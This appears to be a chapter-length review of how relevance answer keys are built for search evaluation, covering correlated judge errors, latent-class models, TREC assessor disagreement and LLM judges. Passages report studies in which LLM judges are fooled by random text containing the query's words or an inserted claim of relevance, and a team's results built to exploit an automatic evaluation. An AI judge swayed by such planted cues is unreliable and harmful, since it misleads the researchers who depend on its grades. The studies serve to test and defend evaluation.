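Three assessors with a pairwise correlation of 0.25 provide as much information as two independent assessors, according to the effective sample size formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The formula measures the information lost to correlation and does not predict how accurate the majority will be.

Panels of language models lose much of the benefit of having several judges because the models tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors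 were independent. The panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth four to six independent ones. But this estimate assumes that annotators are interchangeable, so it can't be used to identify pairs who habitually make the same mistakes.

More accurate models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models that chose the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

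Wrong reference labels could account for some of that correlation. When a label is wrong, every judge who gives the right answer appears to make the same error. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the judges made independent mistakes on 5% of pairs, the apparent correlation would be 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the result for the ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, and a few wrong labels matter much more for judges who are wrong only 8% of the time.

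Shared errors also make a comparison look more certain than it is. Ten judges who vote on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but those votes are not independent. In repeated samples from one category of questions, the difference was significant in 79% of samples when the test treated the votes as independent, and in 52% when it counted each pair once.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

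A simple vote gives a careless assessor as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They developed the method for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers. Statisticians call it a latent-class model because each item belongs to a hidden class, such as "relevant".

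The only input is a list of who gave which answer about which document. The algorithm estimates the prevalence, each assessor's true-positive and false-positive rates, and the probability that each document is relevant:

1. It starts with provisional answers, for example from a majority vote.
2. It treats these answers as correct and counts how often each assessor agreed with them, which gives provisional error rates and a provisional prevalence.
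3. It uses those figures to recalculate the probability that each document is relevant.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, counting each document according to its probability, until the figures stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a small example of step 3. Put in terms of relevance, 20% of documents are relevant and the three assessors have these rates:

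| Assessor | Accepts relevant documents | Accepts irrelevant documents | Vote on this document |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Relevant |
| B | 65% | 30% | Relevant |
| C | 90% | 20% | Not relevant |

For each possible truth, the algorithm multiplies its prevalence by the chance of each vote:

- relevant: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- not relevant: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the document is relevant is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%. The majority voted "relevant", but A and B often accept irrelevant documents and C seldom misses a relevant one.

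In the running example, the first round estimates each assessor's true-positive rate at 81%. This is too high because the majority's key omits many of the documents that the assessors missed. The next rounds give 77% and 75%, and the estimate gradually settles at the true 70%. Dawid and Skene call their algorithm "slow but sure". A document that two assessors accepted ends with a 94% probability of being relevant, and one that only one assessor accepted ends with 6%. Since the three assessors are equally good, the most probable answers are the same as the majority's, but the model also estimates that about 216 relevant documents are missing from the majority's key.

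These calculations assume conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether a document is relevant, one assessor's answer doesn't help predict another's. The estimates require at least three assessors, but with only three, evaluators can't check this assumption. Three assessors' votes provide seven independent counts, and the model has seven unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each assessor. Four assessors provide fifteen counts for nine unknowns, so evaluators can at least check whether the model fits.

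The algorithm can identify an expert only through agreement with others, so the model fails badly when one expert is right and the majority make the same mistakes. Suppose two of three assessors have the usual error rates and make exactly the same decisions, while the third is an expert who recognises 90% of the relevant documents and wrongly accepts only 0.1% of the others. In the best-fitting model, the two who agree are never wrong and the expert recognises 37% of relevant documents. The model reproduces the original key, including its 990 wrong entries.

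Real assessors share mistakes on hard items. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project to mark names in text, in which annotators tended to miss the same difficult ones. Their main study collected up to 25 crowdsourced labels for each use of a word, and the model assigned high certainty to most answers, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. But the model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so shared mistakes would make this certainty too high. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the model to allow for some items being harder than others. This should help when assessors are guessing about a difficult document, but not when they all misunderstand the request.

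For Kohli's nine language models, the Dawid–Skene method hardly helped. It was right on 70.7% of the main set, slightly less often than a simple majority vote, and its largest improvement on any of four datasets was 0.8 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues sensibly recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find shared mistakes and choose a voting method, but someone still has to decide whose answers to trust.

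### Three assessors at TREC in 2016

TREC's Total Recall Track tested systems meant to find nearly every relevant document. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2016) describes a test with 34 topics and 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida. Systems submitted documents one at a time and immediately received the official relevance label for each.

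The organisers also drew a sample of 50 documents per topic from the whole collection, and three other NIST assessors judged each sample independently. The organisers estimated every system's recall five times, using the official key, each of the three assessors' judgments, and the majority of the three. The table shows an automatic baseline and the two teams that combined software with human searching. R is the number of relevant documents in the official key.

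| Documents submitted | System | Official key | Assessor 1 | Assessor 2 | Assessor 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | Baseline | 71% | 48% | 49% | 44% | 62% |
| R | eDiscoveryTeam | 67% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 66% |
| R | catres | 51% | 39% | 39% | 37% | 51% |
| 4R + 1,000 | Baseline | 97% | 73% | 77% | 74% | 92% |
| 4R + 1,000 | eDiscoveryTeam | 87% | 69% | 65% | 61% | 81% |
| 4R + 1,000 | catres | 87% | 63% | 61% | 65% | 76% |

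The baseline's recall after 4R + 1,000 documents was about 75% when measured against any one assessor's judgments, but 92% against the majority's. The single-assessor figures were therefore low largely because the baseline missed documents that only one of the three assessors had judged relevant.

The two leading systems changed order at R documents depending on whose judgments were used. The baseline was ahead with the official key, but eDiscoveryTeam was ahead with each of the three assessors and with their majority. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017) found in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* that neither lead was statistically significant, while catres was significantly behind both systems with the official key and with the majority. The result agrees with Voorhees's experiment, but it doesn't show which of the two leaders was better at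 that depth. The organisers were also not neutral, since the baseline implemented Grossman and Cormack's own method.

eDiscoveryTeam argued that NIST's judgments were flawed and supplied a "corrected" key, which had an average overlap of 0.75 with the official one. Grossman and colleagues scored the systems with both keys, after allowing for documents that eDiscoveryTeam had read before submitting any. With NIST's key, the baseline had 79% recall and eDiscoveryTeam 67%. With eDiscoveryTeam's key, the figures were 74% and 73%. When the baseline also learned from eDiscoveryTeam's key, its recall went back up to 79%. Even a key that differs modestly from the official one can remove a 12-point gap if one of the competitors wrote it.

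A system being evaluated gains an advantage even if it supplies only one of the three votes that decide the answer key. Suppose systems X and Y each find 800 of the 1,000 relevant documents and wrongly return 99 others, and their errors are independent. If the answer key is the majority vote of two human assessors and system X, X scores 87% recall and 81% precision, while Y scores 79% and 74%. Y would have to find about 880 relevant documents to match X's recall. Pooling a system's results for people to judge doesn't create this problem, because being in the pool doesn't count as a vote.

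### Keeping the disagreement

A majority vote treats the minority's answer as a mistake even when it isn't one. For *NormasTCU*, four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts graded 812 pairs of queries and documents as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. They all agreed on 54% of the pairs, mostly ones they graded irrelevant. On 18%, at least one auditor chose "relevant" and another "irrelevant". One query was "Rules of Procedure". The court has such rules, its training institute has its own, and later acts have amended both. One auditor might reasonably accept all of these documents, while another might accept only the court's rules.

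The collection's official key averages the auditors' grades, scored from 0 to 2, and rounds the result. If two auditors chose "irrelevant" (0) and two chose "relevant" (2), the key records "partially relevant" (1), a grade that none of them gave. The individual judgments are also available, so other researchers can combine them differently.

Demeester and colleagues assume that no single true label exists, and score a search result by the probability that a random user would find it relevant. They estimate this probability from documents that two assessors have judged. If second assessors accept 70% of the documents that a first assessor accepted and 5% of those the first rejected, an accepted document scores 0.7 and a rejected one 0.05. The method needs double judgments for only part of the collection, but it requires assessors who can judge as users would. Demeester and colleagues also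 acknowledge that researchers should ideally remove plain mistakes first.

Other measures account for how much assessors disagree as well as their average rating. Maddalena, Roitero and Mizzaro (2017), in *Considering assessor agreement in IR evaluation*, propose a measure that uses all the judgments of a document. Sakai (2017), in *Unanimity-Aware Gain for Highly Subjective Assessments*, gives extra credit to documents whose assessors agree. On a scale from 0 to 3, five ratings of 2 and ratings of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 3 both total 10, but Sakai's method raises the first total to 13 and leaves the second unchanged. In a test with simulated ratings, the order of systems hardly changed, but a few differences between systems gained or lost statistical significance. The purpose of the search determines whether a result that everyone finds fairly good is better than one that divides people.

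Recent work also asks systems to predict the disagreement among assessors. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that reducing several judgments to one label makes a model overconfident about ambiguous cases. The benchmark in *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), which tests models that handle images and text, scores them against the majority where people mostly agree. Where people don't, it compares a model's predictions with the distribution of human answers, partly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the two. If 60% of people choose an answer, a model that predicts 60% has an error of 0, and one that predicts 100% has an error of 0.16.

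A good score of this kind means that a system can predict how a group of people will divide. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that such a system doesn't necessarily make good decisions. The paper proposes penalizing errors more when people agreed and less when they were divided. A system that fails only on disputed documents then scores better than one that makes the same number of errors on obvious ones. This method seems better suited to document review, because it still scores decisions.

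Low prevalence is a problem here too. In the running example, a system that predicts nobody will accept any document would have a Brier score of 0.009, where 0 is ideal. The perfect system, which predicts that everybody will accept the relevant documents and nobody will accept the others, would score 0.005. Both scores look excellent, although the first system finds no relevant documents. Three assessors also give only a rough idea of how a larger group would divide.

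A more basic difficulty is that a distribution of judgments includes careless mistakes as well as opinions. Suppose the key in the running example counts each document by the share of the three assessors who accepted it. On average, the perfect system's measured recall is then 41% and its precision 70%, the same as with a single assessor, so the benefit of the vote is lost. The 41% is the better recall figure only if each assessor really wanted the 990 extra documents on their list. Evaluators can't tell that from the votes alone, so they would again need assessors to reread the disputed documents blind.

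### When a decision needs one answer

A web search engine can serve people who want different things by showing some results for each interpretation of a query. But a lawyer has to either produce a document or withhold it, and a medical reviewer has to either include a study or exclude it. The reviewer can calculate the result with and without a disputed study, but still has to choose one as the main finding.

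The distribution can inform such a decision if somebody also judges how bad each kind of mistake is. If a lawyer thinks that withholding a relevant document is ten times as bad as producing an irrelevant one, the lawyer should produce any document with more than a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being relevant. By the latent-class estimates, this includes the documents that two or three assessors accepted but not the 3,100 that only one accepted, which each have a 6% chance. If withholding is twenty times as bad, the threshold falls to about 5%, and the lawyer should also produce those 3,100 documents, of which about 190 are relevant.

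## Letting a language model write the answer key

The best answer keys so far need several people to read the same documents, which is slow and expensive. A language model can judge thousands of passages for a few dollars. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge, and some now use one to write the whole key.

### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge usually receives one query and one document at a time. The simplest prompt that Marwah Alaofi and colleagues tested in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* asks the model to rate a passage's relevance to a query on the scale NIST's assessors used. A passage gets 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, 2 if it has some answer that may be unclear or buried, 1 if it seems related but has no answer, and 0 if it has nothing to do with the query. The query and the passage follow, and the prompt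 ends with a request for only a number. A program repeats this for every passage and collects the numbers into the answer key.

Longer prompts require an explanation before the grade or break the task into steps. One has the model imagine it is writing a report, as TREC tells its assessors to do. The model then rates how well the passage fits the searcher's likely intent and how trustworthy the page is before giving an overall grade.

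When a model sees each passage separately, earlier passages can't change its standard as they change a person's. In mid-2024, Alaofi and colleagues paid $29.49 to have GPT-4 grade 4,222 passages, and $2.63 to have Meta's Llama 3 70B do the same. A person making two judgments a minute would need about 35 hours to grade that many.

### Early results and the two usual tests

Researchers check an LLM judge in two ways. They compare its grades with people's grades for the same documents, usually using Cohen's kappa. They also rank a set of search systems once with the model's answer key and once with the human key, then compare the two rankings using Kendall's tau.

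In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), Faggioli and colleagues discussed the idea and ran a pilot experiment in which GPT-3.5 re-judged a 2021 TREC test. Tau was 0.86, but they still argued against giving up human judgments. Microsoft was already using LLM judges for its search engine Bing. In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), Thomas and colleagues reported that the models were more accurate than any of the people Microsoft employed to label results.

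Upadhyay and colleagues then reproduced this work and released UMBRELA, an open-source judge with a similar prompt. They used it in a 2024 TREC test of systems that find passages for a language model to use in its answers. Tau between UMBRELA's ranking and the human one was 0.89. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's judgments could replace fully manual ones. By comparison, tau was about 0.88 to 0.90 when Parry and colleagues replaced some or all of the official human judgments for the 2019 test with new human ones.

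A judge can pass the ranking test while disagreeing with people about many documents, as long as the disagreements affect all the systems about equally. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of conversational systems in which automatic measures ranked the systems exactly as people did, but their correlation with people's ratings of individual responses was only 0.12 to 0.61. The paper recommends always reporting both tests.

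### What newer models do

In February 2026, *NormasTCU* compared the grades of three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and Sabiazinho-4, which specialises in Portuguese) with those of the four Brazilian auditors. It measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. Kappa was 0.55 to 0.73 between auditors, but only 0.32 to 0.53 between models and auditors.

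The rankings were more similar. For 15 search systems, tau with the official ranking was 0.81 to 0.92 when systems were scored by nDCG@10, and 0.83 to 0.94 when they were scored only by the position of the first relevant document. Eight of the 15 were variants of the same word-matching formula, so the test covered fewer than 15 distinct kinds of system. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest grading errors but did not produce the best rankings.

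Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, tested a newer and much cheaper kind of model. Jev, released in September 2026, can't write text and only chooses among the answers it is offered. Across four collections, it gave 53% to 65% of documents the same grade as the reference, and at least 94.5% of its grades were within one step of the reference. In the two collections that had expert reference judgments and systems to compare, tau for the system rankings was 0.90 to 0.93.

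None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old, and gpt-5-mini is a small version of a 2025 model. The best current models may well agree with people more often. However, Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 and found that greater accuracy doesn't make the models' remaining errors independent.

### Inflated grades and repeated query words

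LLM judges usually give higher grades than people do. The official *NormasTCU* key labels 513 of its 812 query-document pairs irrelevant, while gpt-5-mini labeled only about 215 irrelevant. Ambiguous queries can't explain most of this gap. The auditors all agreed that 360 of the pairs were irrelevant, but gpt-5-mini rated about half of these at least partly relevant, and DeepSeek-V3.2 about a quarter.

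In the study by Alaofi and colleagues, NIST's assessors had labeled 33% of the passages relevant. Cohere's Command-R+ model labeled 70% to 84% relevant, depending on the prompt. GPT-4o was much closer, at 32% to 41%. But even with the prompt that gave 32%, the assessors had rejected 31% of the passages GPT-4o labeled relevant. If GPT-4o's error rates stayed the same in a pool where only 5% of passages were relevant, about four in five of the passages it labeled relevant would be irrelevant by human standards. The real figure would probably be lower, because the study's passages all came from the top ten results of search systems and many were hard to judge.

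*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On the 2019 and 2020 TREC passage tests, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the human assessor did, and only 5% to 12% lower. They seldom gave an irrelevant passage the top grade, but often called it "related". The probability a model assigned to its chosen grade was almost as high when the grade was wrong as when it was right, so it did not help to find the mistakes. Shortening a passage also tended to lower its grade, even when another model had checked that the meaning was the same.

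Inflation is common but not universal. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked models to judge Wikipedia articles and mark the useful passages, as human assessors had done. Some models accepted too many articles, while larger and newer ones were too strict. The models had particular trouble when only a small part of a long article was relevant. Instructions that don't mention relevance can also make a judge stricter. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) told models to act out different personalities, and a disagreeable one matched human grades most consistently. This personality raised DeepSeek-V3's kappa on one collection from 0.275 to 0.308, perhaps because it counteracted the usual leniency.

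Alaofi and colleagues noticed that the passages models wrongly accepted often contained the query's words. To test this, they made nonsense passages of 100 random words and inserted the query at a random point. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. GPT-4o was the most resistant of the nine models. Most of the larger models also resisted a sentence claiming that the passage contained the exact answer.

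Many irrelevant documents enter a pool because they contain the query's words, so this weakness matters. Agreement scores don't reliably reveal it. The simplest prompt scored well on kappa but was much easier to fool than the others.

### Disagreement about the best systems

Researchers mostly use test collections to find out whether a new method beats the best existing ones. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, therefore re-examined UMBRELA's tau of 0.89 to see how well it reflected agreement about the best methods. The 2024 test had 75 sets of results, and some were so poor that any judge would have put them near the bottom. Among the top 20 by human judgment, tau was only 0.51, so UMBRELA and the human assessors ordered 24% of pairs differently. The human assessors ranked UMBRELA's first choice fifth, and UMBRELA ranked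 theirs sixth.

UMBRELA may not account for all of this disagreement. People had judged only 27 of the 301 queries, too few to separate systems with similar scores, so a second group of people might also have ordered the top 20 differently. Without a second set of human judgments, we can't tell how much of the disagreement is due to the model. The result does show that a high overall tau doesn't guarantee reliable comparisons among the top systems.

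In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) avoided part of this problem by building rankings whose correct order they knew. They started with 100 passages for each query from the 2019 and 2020 TREC tests and sorted them by the official human grades. They then made five worse versions by swapping some of the best passages with some of the worst. By the human grades, the difference between the two versions in each of the 15 possible pairs was statistically significant. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as the judge, put three of those pairs in the wrong order on the 2019 queries and one on the 2020 queries.

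### Judges that favour related systems

The main objection to LLM judges is circularity. A search system can rank passages by the grades a language model gives them. If the same model writes the answer key, the system will score almost perfectly whether or not the grades are right. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because grading passages with a language model is a good way to rank them.

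Clarke and Dietz give two demonstrations from the 2024 test. In the first, a team from Clarke's university, Waterloo, entered results designed to exploit the automatic evaluation. The team pooled the top 20 passages from 15 rankings, had GPT-4o grade them, and then ordered the best ones by having a model compare them. The results ranked fifth under UMBRELA's judgments and 28th under human judgments. The team had used a different prompt from UMBRELA's, so keeping a judge's prompt secret gives limited protection.

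For the second, Clarke and Dietz reordered every system's results by UMBRELA's grades. By human judgment, this consistently improved the results, so developers have a legitimate reason to do it. But when UMBRELA scored the reordered results, twelve systems had nDCG scores above 0.95, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 by human judgment. Tau among the top 60 systems fell from about 0.85 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, meaning seven of the ten pairs were in opposite orders.

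The inflated scores are stronger evidence than the fall in tau, because reordering by the same grades made the systems more alike, and 27 queries can't reliably rank systems whose human scores are within 0.04 of each other. The simulation is also an extreme case, since every system used the grades that later became the answer key.

Balog and colleagues looked for a less direct bias, in favour of systems that use any language model. They compared seven such rankers with the word-matching formula BM25 and with rankings they had made from human grades. The table gives some of the nDCG@10 scores for the 43 queries from 2019.

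| Ranking | Human judgments | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Weakest language-model ranker | 0.673 | 0.881 |
| Ranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Sorted by human grades | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Sorted by human grades, best and worst passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |

The judge placed all seven language-model rankers above the ranking sorted by human grades. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias towards such rankers. But the human-sorted ranking has an unfair lead in the first column, because the same grades were used to produce it and to score it. When Parry and colleagues scored new annotators' grades against the official ones for the same queries, the annotators did only about as well as the leading systems. A second group of people might therefore also have scored the human-sorted ranking much lower.

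BM25 is a fairer comparison because it uses neither a language model nor the human grades. When Gemini was the judge, BM25's score rose by about 0.2, and so did the scores of all seven language-model rankers. The language-model rankers had less room to improve, so Gemini's grading may still have favoured them, but the comparison with BM25 is much weaker evidence of a general bias.

There is better evidence that judges favour closely related models. On the 2020 queries, the Gemini ranker scored below two others under human judgments but came first under all three of the larger Gemini judges. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) found that ranking models used as judges rated their own rankings highest, then those of models in the same family, then those of unrelated models.

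This preference doesn't necessarily extend to model-written text. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rewrites slightly lower grades than the originals, if anything. The experiment covered only this combination of models, and other researchers have found that models prefer their own writing in other tasks.

Dietz and colleagues suggest reducing circularity by reserving one model for judging, or by having several models vote and excluding any related to the system under test. They warn, however, that models from different companies learn from overlapping data. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for evaluating written reports, held up in a test of circularity when it relied on source documents and used models from different families, Claude and Llama. *Judging the Judges* (2025) published 42 sets of model judgments from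 eight teams, which other researchers can use to look for shared biases.

Circularity can also arise between different models in ordinary research. When Fernandes and Pereira used Jev to reorder search results from a collection of web passages, nDCG@10 rose from 0.33 to 0.63. A language model had written the answer key for that collection, so we can't tell how much of the gain human readers would notice.

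### Human answer keys have faults too

The errors in a human answer key are harder to copy than UMBRELA's, because a developer can run UMBRELA on a system's results before submitting them but can't do the same with a NIST assessor. People also make mistakes, though, and their keys can favour some systems over others. Systems can still learn those errors over the years from published judgments.

Clarke and Dietz argue, more fundamentally, that only people can supply a gold standard, because search systems exist to serve people, and that grading by a model is just another ranking method. This is a good reason to give authority to the person who needs the information, but a weaker reason to prefer a hired assessor to a model, since, as Soboroff says, both are predicting what that person would find useful.

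A model's agreement with a fallible assessor can't show on its own that the model is more accurate than the assessor. Suppose a person judges documents relevant or not and is right 90% of the time. A second, equally accurate person whose mistakes are independent would agree with the first on 82% of documents. Now suppose a model agrees with the first person more often, on 88%. The model is right 97.5% of the time if its mistakes are independent of that person's, but only 90% of the time if it repeats four in ten of them. A perfect model would agree on exactly 90%, so a model that agreed on 95% would have to share some of the person's mistakes.

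Evidence from the people who wanted the information can separate these possibilities. Thomas and colleagues used feedback from real Bing searchers to choose a prompt and to compare the model with hired labellers, and the model did substantially better. Choosing the prompt this way gave the model some advantage, and Microsoft stood to save money by replacing labellers, but the design is still sound because neither the model nor the labellers supplied the reference. Microsoft also kept trained human assessors to check the model's labels regularly.

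*NormasTCU* instead compares each auditor's and each model's ranking of systems with the ranking from the auditors' averaged grades. The models were often closer to that ranking than individual auditors were. When systems were ranked by nDCG@10, for example, two auditors had a tau of only 0.54, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for the models. But these two auditors had left 99 and 87 pairs unjudged, while the other two had skipped only seven each and had taus of 0.92 and 0.94. The missing judgments may therefore explain most of the models' advantage on this measure. Two of the models did slightly better than all four auditors when systems were ranked by the position of the first relevant document.

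### Combining human and model judgments

People and models can also grade documents together, most simply by having a model suggest grades and a person correct them. Upadhyay and colleagues tried this with UMBRELA, and also used it to filter documents before people judged them. Neither method produced a ranking of systems closer to the fully manual ranking than UMBRELA alone did.

People who see the model's answer first may correct it too little, as the Redgrave expert may have done when he read an AI tool's reasons. *NormasTCU* describes two other Brazilian collections graded by language models. For one, an expert reviewed the model's grades and agreed with all of them. For the other, people judged a sample themselves, and their kappa with the model was only 0.31. The collections and models differed, but a reviewer's complete agreement is weak evidence that the grades are right.

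It is safer for people to judge first and for the model to flag decisions that may be wrong. In the study by Alaofi and colleagues, GPT-4o disagreed with NIST's assessors on about 21% of the passages. Re-reading these would require about 890 extra judgments, split almost evenly between passages that only the assessor had accepted and passages that only the model had accepted. As in any adjudication, the second reader should not know who decided what. Re-reading only the disagreements also misses mistakes that the assessor and the model share.

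*LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2024) proposes using the model to choose which documents people judge. The method uses a few human judgments to estimate how far the model's predictions can be trusted and to correct them. People then concentrate on documents where the corrected predictions are uncertain. The correction is essential because uncorrected models can be as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. The method could still produce wrong judgments if the model is consistently wrong about a kind of document nobody has checked.

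Models can also fill gaps in an existing human key, instead of following TREC's usual rule that unjudged documents count as irrelevant. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, trained a separate classifier for each topic. They began with monoT5, an existing ranking model, and adjusted it to imitate the decisions of the one assessor who had judged the topic. They then tested it in three steps:

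1. They pretended that only some of the search systems had contributed to the pool, and kept the human judgments of those systems' top 100 documents.
2. The classifiers judged the documents that only the other systems had found.
3. They compared the resulting ranking of systems with the one from the full human key, and repeated this 20 times with different systems.

With enough training data, the classifiers' rankings correlated at about 0.95 with the full human ranking, even when only three or four systems had contributed to the pool. As few as 128 human judgments per topic, typically including about 16 relevant documents, were enough to improve on the usual rule. The improvement was largest for very small pools and shrank as more systems contributed. The classifiers were also more reliable than GPT-4o with UMBRELA's prompt, though a current model might narrow that difference.

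Gienapp and colleagues argue that this avoids circularity because each classifier works for only one topic. A competitor could copy one only by training on the test's own judgments, which would be cheating. The classifier could still favour systems that also use monoT5. It is designed to reproduce one assessor's habits, so it extends the human answer key without correcting it. On a collection of news articles, assessors had rejected 25% to 30% of the documents the classifier accepted as relevant. The experiments covered only topics with at least 50 known relevant documents.

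People can instead write the correct answers and leave the comparison to a model. In a 2025 TREC test, systems had to predict which language models could answer a given question. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), NIST's assessors were originally going to grade the models' answers themselves, but NIST instead supplied correct answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 graded every model's answer against them on a scale from 0 to 2. This gives the judge information that the models under test did not have, which is one of the exceptions to Soboroff's ceiling argument. However, the assessors who developed the questions had access to answers from three language models, including GPT-4o and a small version of GPT-5, so the reference answers may not be fully independent of the models they help to grade.

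## Scoring a system that may be better than its human reference

When human reviewers' decisions serve as the answer key, no system can outscore the reviewers, because their own decisions would score 100%. To find out whether a system is better than its reviewers, evaluators have to score both against the judgments of a third party, who assesses the documents without knowing what either decided.

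### Making the human reviewer a contestant

Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *Better Bill GPT*, used this design for legal bills, which clients check against billing rules before paying. Nine experienced invoice reviewers independently judged 50 invoices containing 492 charges, and their consensus became the answer key. Other lawyers and billing specialists each reviewed a random subset of the invoices, and six language models did the same task. The best model made the right decision to approve or dispute on 92% of invoices, compared with 72% for experienced lawyers. For spotting individual charges that broke the rules, the best model had an F-score of 81% and the best human group 43%. (The F-score is twice the product of recall and precision, divided by their sum.)

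The 92% is the best of six results and, with 50 invoices, has a confidence interval of about 81% to 98%. The researchers refined the models' prompts by repeated testing, while each person had one attempt. If they tested the prompts on the same 50 invoices, the models had practice that the people did not. All the researchers worked for Onit, which sells software for managing legal bills. They could have made the human score easier to interpret by scoring each panel member against the other eight. If panel members also scored about 72%, the best model would have outscored the experts who wrote the key. If they scored about 92%, the lawyers in the comparison were probably just weaker reviewers.

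The referee has to be blind, because knowing that a document came from the discard pile hints at the expected answer. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* illustrates the problem with Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed able to do arithmetic. Experts fitted him with blinders and used questioners who did not always know the answer. Hans was correct only when the questioner knew the answer, so he had been reading the questioner's unintended signals.

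*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), a law-journal article, recommends a blind first pass, then a second look at every document where the referee and the original review differ, with a log of all changes. The second look can catch careless mistakes, but it can only move the referee towards the side whose answers the referee sees. Evaluators should therefore base the comparison on the blind judgments.

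The referee must also be equally independent of the system and the human reviewer. As shown earlier, a referee who misunderstood the briefing in the same way as the reviewer can make a better system look worse than the reviewer. If the system was trained on the referee's earlier decisions, the bias favors the system instead.

The system and the people it is compared with also need to start from the same collection. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* gives an example in which keyword searches keep 70% of the relevant documents, software selects 80% of those, and reviewers accept 75% of what the software selects. Recall for the whole process is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. Comparing the software's 80% with the recall of people who had read the whole collection would favour the software.

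### Blind judgments inside a live review

In a lawsuit, the same reviewers often train the document-review software, decide when to stop reviewing and check the result. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) presents two strategies that avoid this by mixing blind judgments into the review. Both compare the review's recall with the recall people would have achieved by reading every document.

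Nobody has to read every document to make such a comparison. In a simple version, the organisers mix a random sample from the whole collection into the reviewers' ordinary batches. Two people independently judge each sampled document without knowing it is part of a test. One person's decisions stand in for an exhaustive manual review, and the other person acts as the referee.

Suppose the referee accepts 100 of the sampled documents and the first reader accepts 65 of those 100. The estimated recall of an exhaustive manual review is then 65%. The software would have selected 90 of the 100 for review. If the first reader accepts 60 of those 90, the recall of the technology-assisted review is 60 out of 100, or 60%.

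In this version, the technology-assisted review can't have higher recall than the review without software. If the same person makes the same decisions in both, every document found with the software would also have been found without it. The software could still lower cost or improve precision, but it could improve recall only if it could overrule the reader or send disagreements to somebody else. A fair test therefore depends on who makes the final decision as well as on who judges the sample.

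Cormack and colleagues applied their strategies to the Irish insurance lawsuit. Cormack and Grossman later cited the results as consistent with their finding from the Redgrave data. There, software had agreed with an expert more closely than the reviewers who trained it did. Software can be more accurate than its reviewers because it learns general patterns from many decisions, so their occasional mistakes tend to cancel out, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that affects all of their decisions.

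*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the same project compared Grossman and Cormack's software with the leading commercial product. The administrators had to convince the court that their software would find no less than the product their opponents were using. Five pairs of barristers searched 169,000 documents from three company administrators. Each pair reviewed one odd-numbered and one even-numbered category with both products. They used Grossman and Cormack's software first for odd-numbered categories and second for even-numbered ones, so that remembering documents would not always help the same product. A review was meant to stop when fewer than 5% of documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200.

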